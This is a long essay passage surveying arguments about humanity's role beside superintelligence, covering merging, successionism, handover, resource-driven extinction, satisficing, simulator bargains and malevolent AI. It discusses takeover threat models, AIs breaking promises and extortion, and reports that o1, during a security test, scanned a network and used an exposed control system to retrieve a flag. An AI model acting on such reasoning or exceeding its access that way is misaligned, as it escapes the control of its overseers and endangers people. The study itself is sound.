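Altman and Brockman's proposal would hold machines back so that people could keep up with them. People could also keep up by becoming far more intelligent. Some writers think it is a mistake to assume that humans would stay as they are alongside a superintelligence. They expect people to grow into greater minds or merge with them. Successionists go further and think it could be good for AI to replace humanity.

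### Growing into greater minds

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known account of how humans could merge with machines in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted that microscopic robots would travel through the brain's capillaries and link its neurons to computers. The artificial part of each mind would improve much faster than the biological part and would eventually do most of the thinking. The philosopher David Pearce instead expects much of the enhancement to come from genetics. He imagines "biohackers" who edit their own genes to change their senses, moods and intelligence, with each improvement making them better at designing the next.

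Yudkowsky is more concerned with the pace. In *Amputation of Destiny* he complains that the Culture's humans never seem to get smarter in four hundred years, when it seems obvious to him that they should grow into Minds. He wants people to grow at a "eudaimonic rate", a speed that makes for a good life. Those alive now would grow up first and then decide what sort of galaxy to create. Later generations might begin life as Minds.

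This would give Ruth something to do that nobody could do for her. If she took thirty years to become able to hold a whole symphony in her head at once, she would live through every stage of the change, with another stage still to come. A machine could make the change in an afternoon, but she would miss the stages in between.

The first person to comment on the essay objected that the right pace would vary between people, and that among six billion of them somebody's would be "really really fast". That person would become a Mind while everyone else had barely started, and could then make the others' efforts superfluous. A human would then hold the dominant position that humanity had kept machines from taking.

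If growth compounds, even an ordinary person could become far more able than others. Suppose, as a simplification, that a single number measures ability, and that Ruth and her neighbour start with the same score. Hers grows by 3% a year and his by 4%. He would be 2.6 times as able as she is after a century, and 125 times as able after five centuries.

A rule could forbid anyone from getting much smarter much faster than the rest. The commenter finds it odd to restrict one person's intelligence because another isn't ready for it. It seems less odd in Pettit's terms, since a person who gets smarter faster also gains power over the others, and most societies forbid private armies even when their owners mean well. But the rule would make the quickest wait for the slowest, perhaps for centuries. Alternatively, the quickest could move away and leave the others alone, as Yudkowsky would like existing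 Minds to do. Somebody would then have to make sure they stayed away, and only a mind at least as strong could do that. Gradual growth therefore seems to need something like Tegmark's gatekeeper, which would again leave people depending on a power they couldn't overrule.

### Whether merging would keep people useful

Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), doubts that people will merge with AI unless somebody works hard to make it happen. Surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. Pacemakers and cochlear implants are exceptions, though they mostly make up for something the body can't do. Alexander also thinks merging would be much harder than connecting a brain to a computer. Having a calculator implanted in the head is hardly better than holding one. To think like an AI, a person would need new wiring in every part of the brain, and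 it would be unclear in what sense the brain was still theirs.

Alexander's best evidence comes from chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects any similar period for thinking in general to end long before anyone knows how to merge a brain with an AI. A few eccentric rich people might then merge with one, but they would be only slightly less far behind the machines than everyone else.

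One game is a small sample, but the reasoning applies widely. If the artificial part of a merged mind does nearly all the thinking, as Kurzweil predicts, a competitor can save resources by leaving out the human part. This is a strong objection to merging as a way of staying useful. It doesn't affect Yudkowsky's proposal, in which people grow because they would enjoy it and nobody has to outcompete a machine.

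### Whether the result would still be human

Emerj's *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?*, an undated survey of 32 AI researchers, found that 63% expected humans to have a role once machines had far surpassed them, and only one researcher was sure they wouldn't. Those who expected people and machines to merge were especially hopeful, though their hope may depend on what they call human. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers, said that minds able to compete with AI would have to change so much that no relevant trace of humanity remained. Kurzweil thinks the merged minds he envisions would still be human, because he considers going beyond one's limits the defining human trait.

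Whether the altered mind is still Ruth is a separate question from whether it is still human. A six-year-old loses interest in almost everything she cares about as she grows up, and nobody thinks she has died. If Ruth changes gradually and chooses each step, she can reasonably claim to be the same person at the end. The roboticist Hans Moravec went further in *Mind Children* (1988), imagining a robot surgeon who replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time, while the patient checks that nothing feels different. Moravec thought the patient would survive because a person is a pattern rather than a particular piece of matter, a view philosophers still dispute.

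Ruth might therefore keep a role even if she stopped being human. This could satisfy someone who cares about Ruth, but it might not satisfy someone who cares about humanity. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, Hoel treats keeping humanity human as a basic moral principle needing no further justification. He argues that the more a civilisation differs from people today, the less able anyone is to judge whether it is good. This is a good reason to be cautious about irreversible changes, but a weaker reason to think the result would be bad, because a civilisation can be good even if we can't judge it. A medieval monk would have found much of modern life unrecognisable and misjudged some of it.

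People who declined enhancement would live among people who accepted it. Tijn van der Zant told Emerj that both groups would be part of the world but wouldn't have equal influence on its development. Another respondent, Andras Kornai, expected the rich to live comfortably and the poor to be ignored. If Ruth refuses enhancement and her sister accepts it, her sister may come to relate to her roughly as a superintelligence would. Affection might protect Ruth for a while, but her sister's goals could change along with her mind. Enhancement would also not be fully voluntary if people needed it to hold a job or follow a public debate.

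### Whether succession is inevitable

Successionists often pair a factual claim, that AI will displace humans, with a value claim, that this could be good. Moravec made both claims. He called intelligent machines our "mind children" and expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a time and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away".

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the AI method called reinforcement learning, gives the factual claim an explicit argument. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable for four reasons:

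1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity or can decide how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument, but two are open to doubt. Countries can agree to stop one thing without a world government, as they did with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those chemicals had substitutes, so giving up superintelligence would be much harder, though not impossible. The fourth step fits the history of humans and lions better than it fits human politics, where physicists rarely hold power. A superintelligence might also have goals that led it to leave power with people. Sutton's argument makes succession look likely if everyone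 carries on as now. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that machines will replace people, because it allows power to pass to "augmented humans".

Some people expect a superintelligence to take control from humanity but don't think it should. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a large AI company who expected a machine, benevolent if all went well, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't want this but thought it was too late to stop superintelligence. Critics call the belief that humanity *should* give up control in this way "handoverism". It differs from full succession because people could live on under the machine.

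The subject became a public dispute in late 2026. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that he or his company supports handover, but argues that Amodei's writings suggest otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that handover is a bad solution but have no better one. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence.

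### Whether succession could be good

Sutton welcomes succession for separate reasons. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so he would count building a new one as a great success. He also takes what he calls the point of view of the universe and divides its history into four stages: dust, stars, planets with life, and now designed beings. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. A National University of Singapore news report quotes him calling the outcome an "unalloyed good".

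The four stages show at most that something new would be happening, and newness alone is no reason for pride. The Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in a billion years or so, and that will also be a new stage. When Sutton suggested that people could choose to regard AIs as their offspring, Patel replied that Nazis were human too, and that people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand over power to them. Patel would want AIs to have good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, as parents want for their children.

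Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that this doesn't stop parents from teaching their children to be honest. Sutton then added the condition that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can stop succession, because people who would refuse it would then have no choice.

In *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his interview series "Worthy Successor", Faggella looks for the kinds of posthuman intelligence that "deserve to steer the future". He defines a worthy successor as a mind so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it decide the course of life in their place. It must be conscious and able to keep developing and having new kinds of experience. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, think humans have absolute value and should be preserved. They would turn to a successor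 only if something like an incurable virus was about to end humanity. The successor's task would be to preserve and hand down what was valuable about people.

Alexander would also want a successor to be conscious, and would accept it more readily if it consisted of many distinct individuals who cared about art, science and philosophy. He can imagine robots and cyborgs settling the galaxy, squabbling over politics and remembering their human ancestors fondly. He can also imagine an unconscious machine turning the galaxy into paperclips. It would study physics to help it make paperclips, but would have no reason to make music.

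Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, which is a serious problem for all these proposals. If people handed the world to a successor that turned out to feel nothing, there might be nobody left for whom anything mattered. Waiting for a better test would also have drawbacks, but people could still hand over the world later.

A conscious successor might even matter more than people do. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether some beings could have a higher moral standing than humans, as most people think humans have a higher standing than dogs. Even if they could, that wouldn't necessarily entitle them to replace humans, just as few people think humans' higher standing entitles them to wipe out dogs.

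### Replacement by force and without consent

Alexander has a further objection that would apply even to a conscious, artistic successor. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources, crewed by aliens who are more advanced than people and have hopes and dreams of their own. Alexander thinks even Google co-founder Larry Page, who once called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, would want humanity to fight back if it could. He argues that Native Americans who didn't want colonists to wipe them out were not being racist. In his view, beings that would kill people for their land are violating basic rights and are less superior than they think.

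A utilitarian could reply that people's instinct to resist invaders exists because resistance deters the next invader, which is irrelevant if an invasion can happen only once. On this view, the total good in the lives that follow is what counts. But this reply would also justify killing a small, isolated people to make room for a larger and happier one, provided nobody ever found out. Anyone who rejects that has reason to accept Alexander's objection.

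The objection doesn't rule out a peaceful succession in which people stop having children because they prefer the company of machines, but Yudkowsky's worry about authority does apply to that case. He refuses to create a conscious superintelligence on his own authority because doing so might commit all of humanity to handing over to a successor, and so "amputate someone else's destiny". Growiec would object even to a democratic decision, because he thinks humanity never wants to be subordinate to anything.

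Critics also disagree about whom to call a successionist. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) applies the word to people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, replies that many who reject that idea still want their own uploaded or machine-merged descendants to replace the biological species. People who remain biological could fare much the same under either outcome, but those who would be uploaded would live on under the second rather than be replaced.

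Alexander concludes that an acceptable successor won't appear by default. He argues that the work needed to make one would also let people trust it to help decide humanity's fate. Even a convinced successionist therefore has a reason to do that work first.

### Working out shared values

In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), Zeng, Zhao and colleagues propose that humans and superintelligence share the world and work out its values together. They see no reason a superintelligence would keep to conventional human values, and expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. Humans would have to learn to respect those claims and give up some of their biases.

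Zeng and colleagues propose that people supervise AI from outside, with automated tools that detect and explain departures from human values, and make the final decisions themselves. Developers would meanwhile try to give AI a sense of self, empathy, and an ability to work out what others think and feel, so that it cared about people without being told to. Zeng and colleagues compare this to bringing up a child, and say it must begin while people can still control AI. They stress that understanding what others think and feel is not enough, because a machine could use that understanding to deceive.

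If this worked, people would have a needed role that no machine could take over, since an agreement between two parties requires both. But the arrangement's two parts conflict when humans and the superintelligence disagree. If humans make the ultimate decisions, the superintelligence would only advise on its own rights. If they don't, it could probably talk them into whatever it preferred, and everyone might sincerely describe the result as shared values. Giving the superintelligence a right to exist would also make it harder to justify switching it off. Zeng and colleagues say a failure on either side would be enough to ruin the arrangement.

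### What this means for the three cases

A benevolent superintelligence would give Ruth the best chance of growing. It could make enhancement safe, offer it to everyone and protect those who refused. She might never catch up with the machine, so she might not be needed, but she would have plenty to do and could choose how far to enhance herself. The machine would not replace people against their will, though it might let humanity dwindle if people wanted that, as in Tegmark's descendants scenario.

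Under an indifferent superintelligence, people would have to enhance themselves without its help and probably in competition with it. Alexander's chess example suggests they would lose. Zeng's negotiations would have little chance of success, because the machine would agree to terms only while they suited its other goals. Successionists might still call the outcome good if the machine was conscious and led a rich life, even though humans would have no role in it. If the machine only made paperclips, Faggella and Alexander would both consider the outcome a disaster.

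A hostile superintelligence that took over by killing people would fail Sutton's condition that change be voluntary, and Alexander's that it not come by force. Someone who judged a successor only by its mind and its future achievements would find it harder to object. They could count the deaths as a harm, but they might conclude that everything the machine could experience over billions of years outweighed the loss of eight billion lives.

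## The case that an indifferent superintelligence would leave no role

A superintelligence that did not care about people could kill Ruth without any wish to hurt her. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that such a machine would destroy all sentient life on Earth, because it could use the resources that keep that life going and would have no reason to hold back.

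### Other uses for the Earth and the Sun

Soares begins with Yudkowsky's remark that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it had another use for their atoms. Living things also contain energy, which is why animals eat them. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years.

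The Sun emits as much energy in less than a two-thousandth of a second as the whole Earth receives from it in ten days. The biosphere would therefore be useful to the machine only at the start, before it had captured much of the Sun's output. Soares thinks even that early use could be worthwhile, because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach and a machine that started sooner would reach more of them.

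Soares responds to the common objection that the machine could mine asteroids and leave the Earth alone by arguing that it could exploit both. In his view, it would burn the forests as long as they yielded more energy than it used to collect them, however much energy it got elsewhere. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to how people treat chimpanzees. Hardly anyone wants chimpanzees dead, and some people work hard to protect them. They are still endangered because people also want land and wood, and can take the chimpanzees' forest without giving up any land they already have.

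People would also die if the machine never touched the Earth but used all of the Sun's light. *Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher, 2026) explains why it would probably do so. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release only about as much energy as the Sun does in half a day. Heat is a tighter limit. Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would warm the planet by about 0.7°C, and running machinery here on 1% of the Sun's total output would destroy the surface within days. A machine would have to work in space to use energy on that scale.

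It could do so by building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors that orbit a star and capture its light. Drescher works through a design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in which machines take Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors, using the energy from each batch to build the next. This takes 31 years, but because the growth is exponential, most of the work happens near the end. For 27 years Ruth would notice almost no change in the sunlight. In the 28th it would fall by a few per cent, and over the next two or three years it would disappear. Earth's surface would freeze within months, although the oceans would take centuries.

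### A humanity that could build a rival

Soares's second argument would apply even if the machine had no use for the Earth. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could compete with the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching everyone forever, since people would keep looking for ways around the surveillance. A machine that killed people for this reason would count as hostile, like the pi machine that kills its engineers.

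A commenter on Soares's essay replies that an advanced machine could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, using few resources compared with those needed to feed that person. That is plausible if the machine already has a swarm around the Sun. In its first months, when a human-built rival would be most dangerous to it, it might not be able to spare the guards. It could instead destroy the world's chip factories, which would set people back by decades and leave the farms alone. Soares assigns a low probability to a future in which humanity survives but is held permanently at a low level of technology.

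He also answers the objection that people haven't wiped out cows. He says cows are safe because nobody can yet take one apart and make something more useful from the pieces, and that their numbers may collapse once laboratories can grow good meat. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like having them around, and an indifferent machine wouldn't feel that way about people.

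### What sunlight for the Earth would cost

Some effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, argue that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would not need the Earth's share. Yudkowsky answers them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). A machine that enclosed the Sun in collectors but left a hole for the Earth would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy. Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, would lose the same share of his fortune by giving away $77. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not spare the Earth's sunlight just because the loss was small, as Arnault would not send someone $77 just because he could afford it.

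The comparison shows only that being able to afford something is no reason to do it. Yudkowsky stresses that he isn't calling Arnault mean. Arnault could spend $77 on a biscuit, but he would do it because he wanted to, and his wealth would explain very little. Even if he spent his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would make a little over two billion purchases. There are far more than two billion things he could buy, so he would probably never buy any particular one.

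It doesn't prove that the machine would refuse unless the machine gives people no weight, a premise Yudkowsky defends elsewhere. In the comments on Soares's essay, Paul Christiano replies that even a slight preference for human survival could outweigh such a small loss, but a machine with that preference would not be indifferent. Yudkowsky adds that a machine that cared about people wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

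The figure of $77 is also too low for most real designs. Drescher points out that the Earth moves, so a hole in a fixed structure would soon face the wrong way. The collectors could move aside as the Earth passed, but each would need an engine and sensors. Otherwise, the machine would have to leave a ring empty all the way round. Drescher puts this ring at about 4 parts in 100,000 of the sphere, nearly 100,000 times as much as the hole.

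Yudkowsky and Drescher both treat the Sun as a point, although it is about 109 times as wide as the Earth. A collector near Mercury's orbit blocks some of the Earth's light whenever it passes in front of any part of the Sun's disc. If the collectors left a hole sized for a point, people on Earth would see about a thirty-thousandth of the disc and would freeze almost as surely as with no hole. Correcting for this greatly raises the estimates of how much sunlight a superintelligence would have to give up to spare the Earth.

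| What the machine leaves clear, at Mercury's distance | Share of the Sun's output lost | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Hole that follows the Earth, Sun as a point | 4.5 parts in 10 billion | $77 |
| Empty ring, Sun as a point | 4 parts in 100,000 | about $7 million |
| Hole that follows the Earth, full disc | 1.4 parts in 100,000 | about $2.3 million |
| Empty ring, full disc | 0.74% | about $1.3 billion |

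The machine could spare the Earth with less loss of energy by placing its collectors almost as far out as the Earth, which would take nearly seven times the area, or by capturing all the sunlight and lighting the Earth with lamps. But someone would have to design, build and maintain either arrangement. Drescher notes that even a swarm built to spare the Earth would begin to block its sunlight as collectors failed and drifted. Yudkowsky argues that an indifferent machine wouldn't give up even the equivalent of $77, so a larger sacrifice would support his argument and undermine the hope that sparing the Earth would take too little energy for the machine to notice.

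### Whether the machine would ever have enough

Soares's argument from resources works only if the machine can always use more resources. People stop wanting more oxygen once they have enough to breathe. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to have one car painted red might paint the car and stop, and Ruth could go on growing beans.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a machine would stop using resources once it had made a car red. It could never be completely certain that the car was red, so it could spend more energy on checking. It could also build defences against anyone who might paint the car blue, including aliens who might arrive in millions of years. Most machines would have more than one goal, and the companion argues that one insatiable goal is enough to make the whole set insatiable. Suppose a single power station fully satisfies 99.9% of a machine's preferences, and the remaining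 0.1% is a preference for as many gold obelisks as possible. Once the power station is running, only more obelisks can satisfy the machine's preferences further, so it will turn everything else into obelisks.

This argument depends on the machine having no competing preference. If it also disliked disturbing things, or cared much less about next century than about today, its wish for obelisks would have to outweigh that. So the argument shows that a miscellaneous set of goals could easily be insatiable, but not that every such set must be.

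Designers might instead build a machine that stops when a result is good enough, which researchers call satisficing. Suppose it needs only a 99% chance that the car is red. Painting the car and leaving gives 99.5%, while painting it and surrounding it with an army gives 99.9999%. A machine that maximized the chance would build the army. The satisficing machine would accept either plan, and its goal gives it no reason to prefer the one that leaves people alone.

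*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also from the companion, makes a related point with the example of a man who hates work and seems harmless until he sees a chance to create a tireless servant to do everything for him. A lazy superintelligence might likewise build an energetic one, or remove its own laziness if that took little effort. *Can we just make it lazy?* gives the technical version as "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." A designer could try to make the machine also care what its servants do, but Yudkowsky and Soares think training would produce at best a superficial habit, which would fail once the machine was clever enough to examine and change itself.

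Yudkowsky's evidence that training produces determination comes from o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. During a security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control system the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the flag. Yudkowsky thinks this kind of persistence comes from the same training that lets a model solve hard problems. He compares it to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn although it has no feelings about winning.

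These examples show that a system can be resourceful, which is different from having goals it can never satisfy. Stockfish tries to win pawns but pursues nothing after checkmate, and a model could go to great lengths to capture a flag and then pursue nothing further. Training rewards systems for completing particular tasks, so it could plausibly produce limited goals like these, such as getting a high score or continuing to run. While such a system was weak, it would also have a reason not to attack humanity, because it might fail and lose what it already had. That reason would disappear once it was sure of winning.

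Yudkowsky's better argument is that people would keep building AIs even if some were content with very little. If OpenAI made an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, a competitor would carry on. Many people retire once they have a million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, keep going. Similarly, a thousand contented superintelligences wouldn't save the Earth's sunlight if the next one wanted all of it, unless they had some reason to stop it. Yudkowsky accepts that an international treaty against building superintelligence anywhere would answer this argument.

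A superintelligence with limited goals could still kill people while pursuing them. Its goals might require only a few solar systems' worth of matter, but it would start from the Earth, and the quickest way to begin would be to use what was here. According to the companion, such a machine could reach all its goals without killing anyone, but it might not bother to spare people if it didn't care about them at all.

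### Studying people and keeping options open

An indifferent machine might still find people useful. Chakrabarti (2025), in *Epistle to the Successor*, collects reasons why it might in a letter to future AIs, updating one that James Miller and colleagues wrote in 2023. Chakrabarti hopes AIs will come across the letter in their training data. The letter assumes that they neither love nor hate people, and tries to appeal to their own interests.

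Humanity is the only known advanced species produced by evolution, so a machine that expected to meet others might want to study it. Chakrabarti suggests that human minds may also handle information in ways that complement the machine's. As the machine learns more, it might discover a use for people that it can't yet foresee. Killing them would rule that out, or force the machine to spend resources bringing them back.

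Yudkowsky and Soares answer the first point in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, where they argue that a machine could learn whatever it needed to without feeling anything like fascination. If it did enjoy interesting minds, it could build more interesting ones out of the matter humans are made of. If it wanted a record of its origins, it could scan people's brains or preserve them in something like amber.

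The argument about options is also weaker if the superintelligence could keep records. A detailed scan of everyone alive, with samples of the other species, would preserve most future uses and take up much less room than a living planet. Chakrabarti warns that people brought back from the dead would trust the machine less. That would be a serious drawback if the superintelligence needed their trust, but it could presumably get what it wanted from them without it. At first, though, it might not know how to make a good enough scan, which would give it some reason to wait.

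A superintelligence that kept humans for research also wouldn't need all eight billion. Biologists studying a beetle species keep a few hundred, under conditions they choose. To study how people behave when left to themselves, the superintelligence would have to leave some of them alone, but it could do that on one island.

### Who might be watching

In the letter, Chakrabarti also warns the machine that others may judge it by how it treats people. Aliens may have picked up Earth's radio signals and be watching now. Another AI, loyal to humans, might be in hiding. The machine could also come to fear its own creations. Nothing travels faster than light, so it couldn't closely control the agents it sent to distant stars, and their goals might drift away from its own. By sparing its makers, it might help establish a norm that would protect it from those agents.

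Even a tiny risk could give a superintelligence reason to spare the Earth. If doing so meant giving up 4.5 parts in ten billion of its resources, a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody would otherwise take everything it had would be enough to justify it. But the superintelligence could imagine watchers who objected to almost anything, such as taking Mercury apart or allowing a species as violent as ours to survive. Chakrabarti's partial answer is that if powerful aliens are already watching, they have let life on Earth continue so far, so leaving it alone is less likely to offend them than destroying it.

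A watcher powerful enough to punish a superintelligence might also have better ways of judging it. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss trust between superintelligences in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*. MIRI's researchers wrote programs that could read one another's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even when their code is different. Superintelligences might also judge one another by reading code, and would then learn little from how each had treated a weaker species.

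People couldn't secure their place by making a deal with an AI while it was still weak, because they can't read its code well enough to tell whether it would keep its word. Suppose they let it grow in return for a promise to leave them the Earth. They would release it whether or not it was honest. A superintelligence looking back would see that its honesty had made no difference to its release, so it would have nothing to gain by keeping the promise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a superintelligence to a used-car dealer who is honest with mechanics and sells broken cars to everyone else.

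### A bargain with possible simulators

The most developed proposal comes from David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He imagines a civilisation like ours that builds a superintelligence sharing its values and spreads across much of the universe. Matolcsi wants such a civilisation to run many simulations of societies that are about to build AI, and to watch any simulated AI that takes over its world. If the AI left people free and altered itself so that it would not harm them for at least a billion years, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harmed people, it would get at most a computer to run on.

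A real AI that had just taken over the real Earth couldn't tell that it wasn't in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the probability it gives to being in one. If it spares people, it gains ten planets with probability *p* and gives up one planet, the Earth, with probability 1 − *p*. A machine that values planets equally should therefore spare people when

10*p* > 1 − *p*

which is true whenever *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. The simulators could lower this threshold by offering more planets.

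The machine would have to bind itself not to harm people before it was clever enough to test whether its world was real. If it later became sure that it wasn't in a simulation, it would already be unable to harm them. Matolcsi admits that it would be difficult for the machine to alter its own goals so reliably. He also accepts that it might kill a great many people during the takeover, when speed would be worth more to it than a few planets.

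A superintelligence may lose much more than one planet by sparing people if doing so slows it down. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that about three galaxies pass out of reach every year. Ten planets wouldn't make up for a year's delay, but three galaxies are only about one part in five billion of those still within reach. Matolcsi thinks enough people would want to save their counterparts in less fortunate worlds for the simulators to offer that much. Commenters doubt that anyone can commit to this today, because nobody can force their descendants to follow through once the danger is over.

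Another commenter points out that the machine could use the same strategy. After wiping out humanity, it could run its own simulations of young AIs and reward the ones that had ignored people. A young AI would then have to guess whose simulation it was in. Matolcsi replies that humans who badly wanted to save the Earth would offer larger rewards than a machine that valued it as only one planet.

Soares objects in the comments that the survivors might be too rare to pay. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch of reality. If humanity could have succeeded only by winning 75 coin tosses in a row, there would be one successful branch for about every 40 billion trillion failures, and even if the successful branches spent everything they had, they could hardly buy a single star for the others. Matolcsi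 thinks success is much more likely than that, and that branches which separated from ours decades ago could also pay. Soares agrees that 75 coin tosses could change a great deal over fifty years, including who was born.

Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would take this sort of reasoning seriously, and Matolcsi himself lists the possibility that it wouldn't. The bargain also still depends on someone caring about people enough to give up planets for them, even if that someone lives in another world.

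### Specimens and bystanders

If the machine spared people to study them, they would live as specimens. Ruth would stay alive, and she might be comfortable if comfort didn't spoil the results. She would have self-direction only if the machine was studying free choices. It would want information from her, but we don't usually say that an experimental animal has a job, and the machine would probably find a better subject before long. If it kept only a scan of her brain, she would not survive unless it ran the scan, and perhaps not even then.

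Matolcsi's bargain would leave people as bystanders, which is considerably better. He would hand over the full ten planets only if people stayed physically alive and free, with the machine intervening just enough to stop them from destroying themselves or building another AI. Ruth would survive and direct her own life, much as she did in the valley that no machine wanted. How well she lived would depend on what people could do for themselves, although Matolcsi would hand over as many as ten more planets for improvements to the Earth. Her neighbours might need her, but the machine would need only her continued existence, whatever she did with her day.

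The pseudonymous writer A. Nobody proposes an exception, in which a superintelligence devoted to a single task keeps people as caretakers and a last line of defence. People would be needed if some disaster could disable every machine at once but leave people able to restart them. Someone might spend her life next to a restart switch and never have to press it. But a superintelligence could probably build a simple backup machine that was immune to the same disaster and, unlike people, didn't need food.

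Humans kept as specimens, bystanders or caretakers would not have the final say. Most would also be safe only while the machine judged them worth keeping. Specimens would lose their place once it had learned enough, and caretakers once it had built a better backup. Matolcsi's bystanders would be more secure, because the machine would have committed to sparing them before it found out whether anyone would reward it.

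## The case that a hostile superintelligence would leave no role

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that some futures in which people survive would be worse than extinction. A hostile superintelligence would take an interest in people and might work to keep them alive, but that would not necessarily give them more of a place than they would have under an indifferent one.

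### Four kinds of malevolence

Writers call a machine malevolent for four reasons. It might want people to suffer. It might hurt them to pressure someone else. It might obey cruel people. Or its designers might give it almost the right goal, with a mistake that leads to terrible results.

Few writers expect a machine to want suffering for its own sake. According to Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the worry is that a superintelligence will be indifferent to people unless its designers work hard to make it otherwise, not that it would turn evil. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann suggest one way cruelty could still arise. Psychopathy and sadism evolved in some humans, presumably because they were useful in certain circumstances, and similar traits might help some AIs win if developers trained them by making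 them compete. Althaus and Baumann give no probability for this, and aren't sure how far the idea of malevolence applies to machines. An AI that had learned to crush its rivals would also have no particular reason to hurt Ruth, because she isn't a rival.

A machine could hurt people without wanting them to suffer, in order to threaten someone who cares about them. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence in conflict with another party that wants to prevent suffering. It could create huge numbers of suffering minds and offer to stop in return for concessions. Suppose it demands resources worth 100 to it, carrying out the threat would cost it 1, and the other side gives in with probability *q*. The threat is worth making when

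100*q* > 1 − *q*

which is true whenever *q* is more than 1/101, or about 1%. So if cruelty is cheap, threats can pay even when they nearly always fail. They stop paying if the other side is certain never to give in. They also require a rival with something to offer. A superintelligence that already controlled everything would gain nothing by threatening Ruth, because nobody who cared about her would have anything it couldn't simply take.

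Althaus and Baumann write mainly about people who are manipulative, narcissistic, psychopathic and sadistic. These traits tend to occur together, and Althaus and Baumann think Hitler, Mao and Stalin showed all of them. People with these traits often crave power, so they may be unusually common among leaders. An obedient machine could carry out such a person's wishes without any ill will of its own. If Stalin had possessed one, along with a way to live forever, nobody could have restrained him. Althaus and Baumann are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders worsen humanity's long-term prospects, and they admit that historians may look harder for vices in leaders who did great harm.

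Cruelty on this scale wouldn't require a dictator. Sotala and Gloor consider a case where the creators of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy and never interfere there. If one person in a million used their planet to torment others, there would be 8,000 such planets. A rule against torture would prevent this, but only if somebody thought of it beforehand.

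Sotala and Gloor also discuss what Bostrom calls flawed realization, in which a machine gets human values mostly right but makes a mistake that ruins the result. A machine that learned values from history, for example, might give too much weight to some that people have since abandoned. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause improper dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. A machine that merely gave pain too little weight would bear nobody ill will, but one that had learned that wrongdoers ought to suffer would be hostile in the full sense, because it would want some people to be in pain.

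### Why hatred would be hard to create by chance

A machine can hate people only if it has a goal that refers to them. The pi machine's goal refers only to digits, and nearly all other possible goals leave people out too. Gloor uses Yudkowsky's idea of a space of all possible minds, in which all the humans who have ever lived occupy one tiny region. Most minds outside that region would lack human emotions such as empathy, and presumably spite as well. Making a machine want people to suffer would require as much precision as making it want them to flourish, because either goal has to specify people and what matters to them. This is the main reason to think pure malevolence is unlikely.

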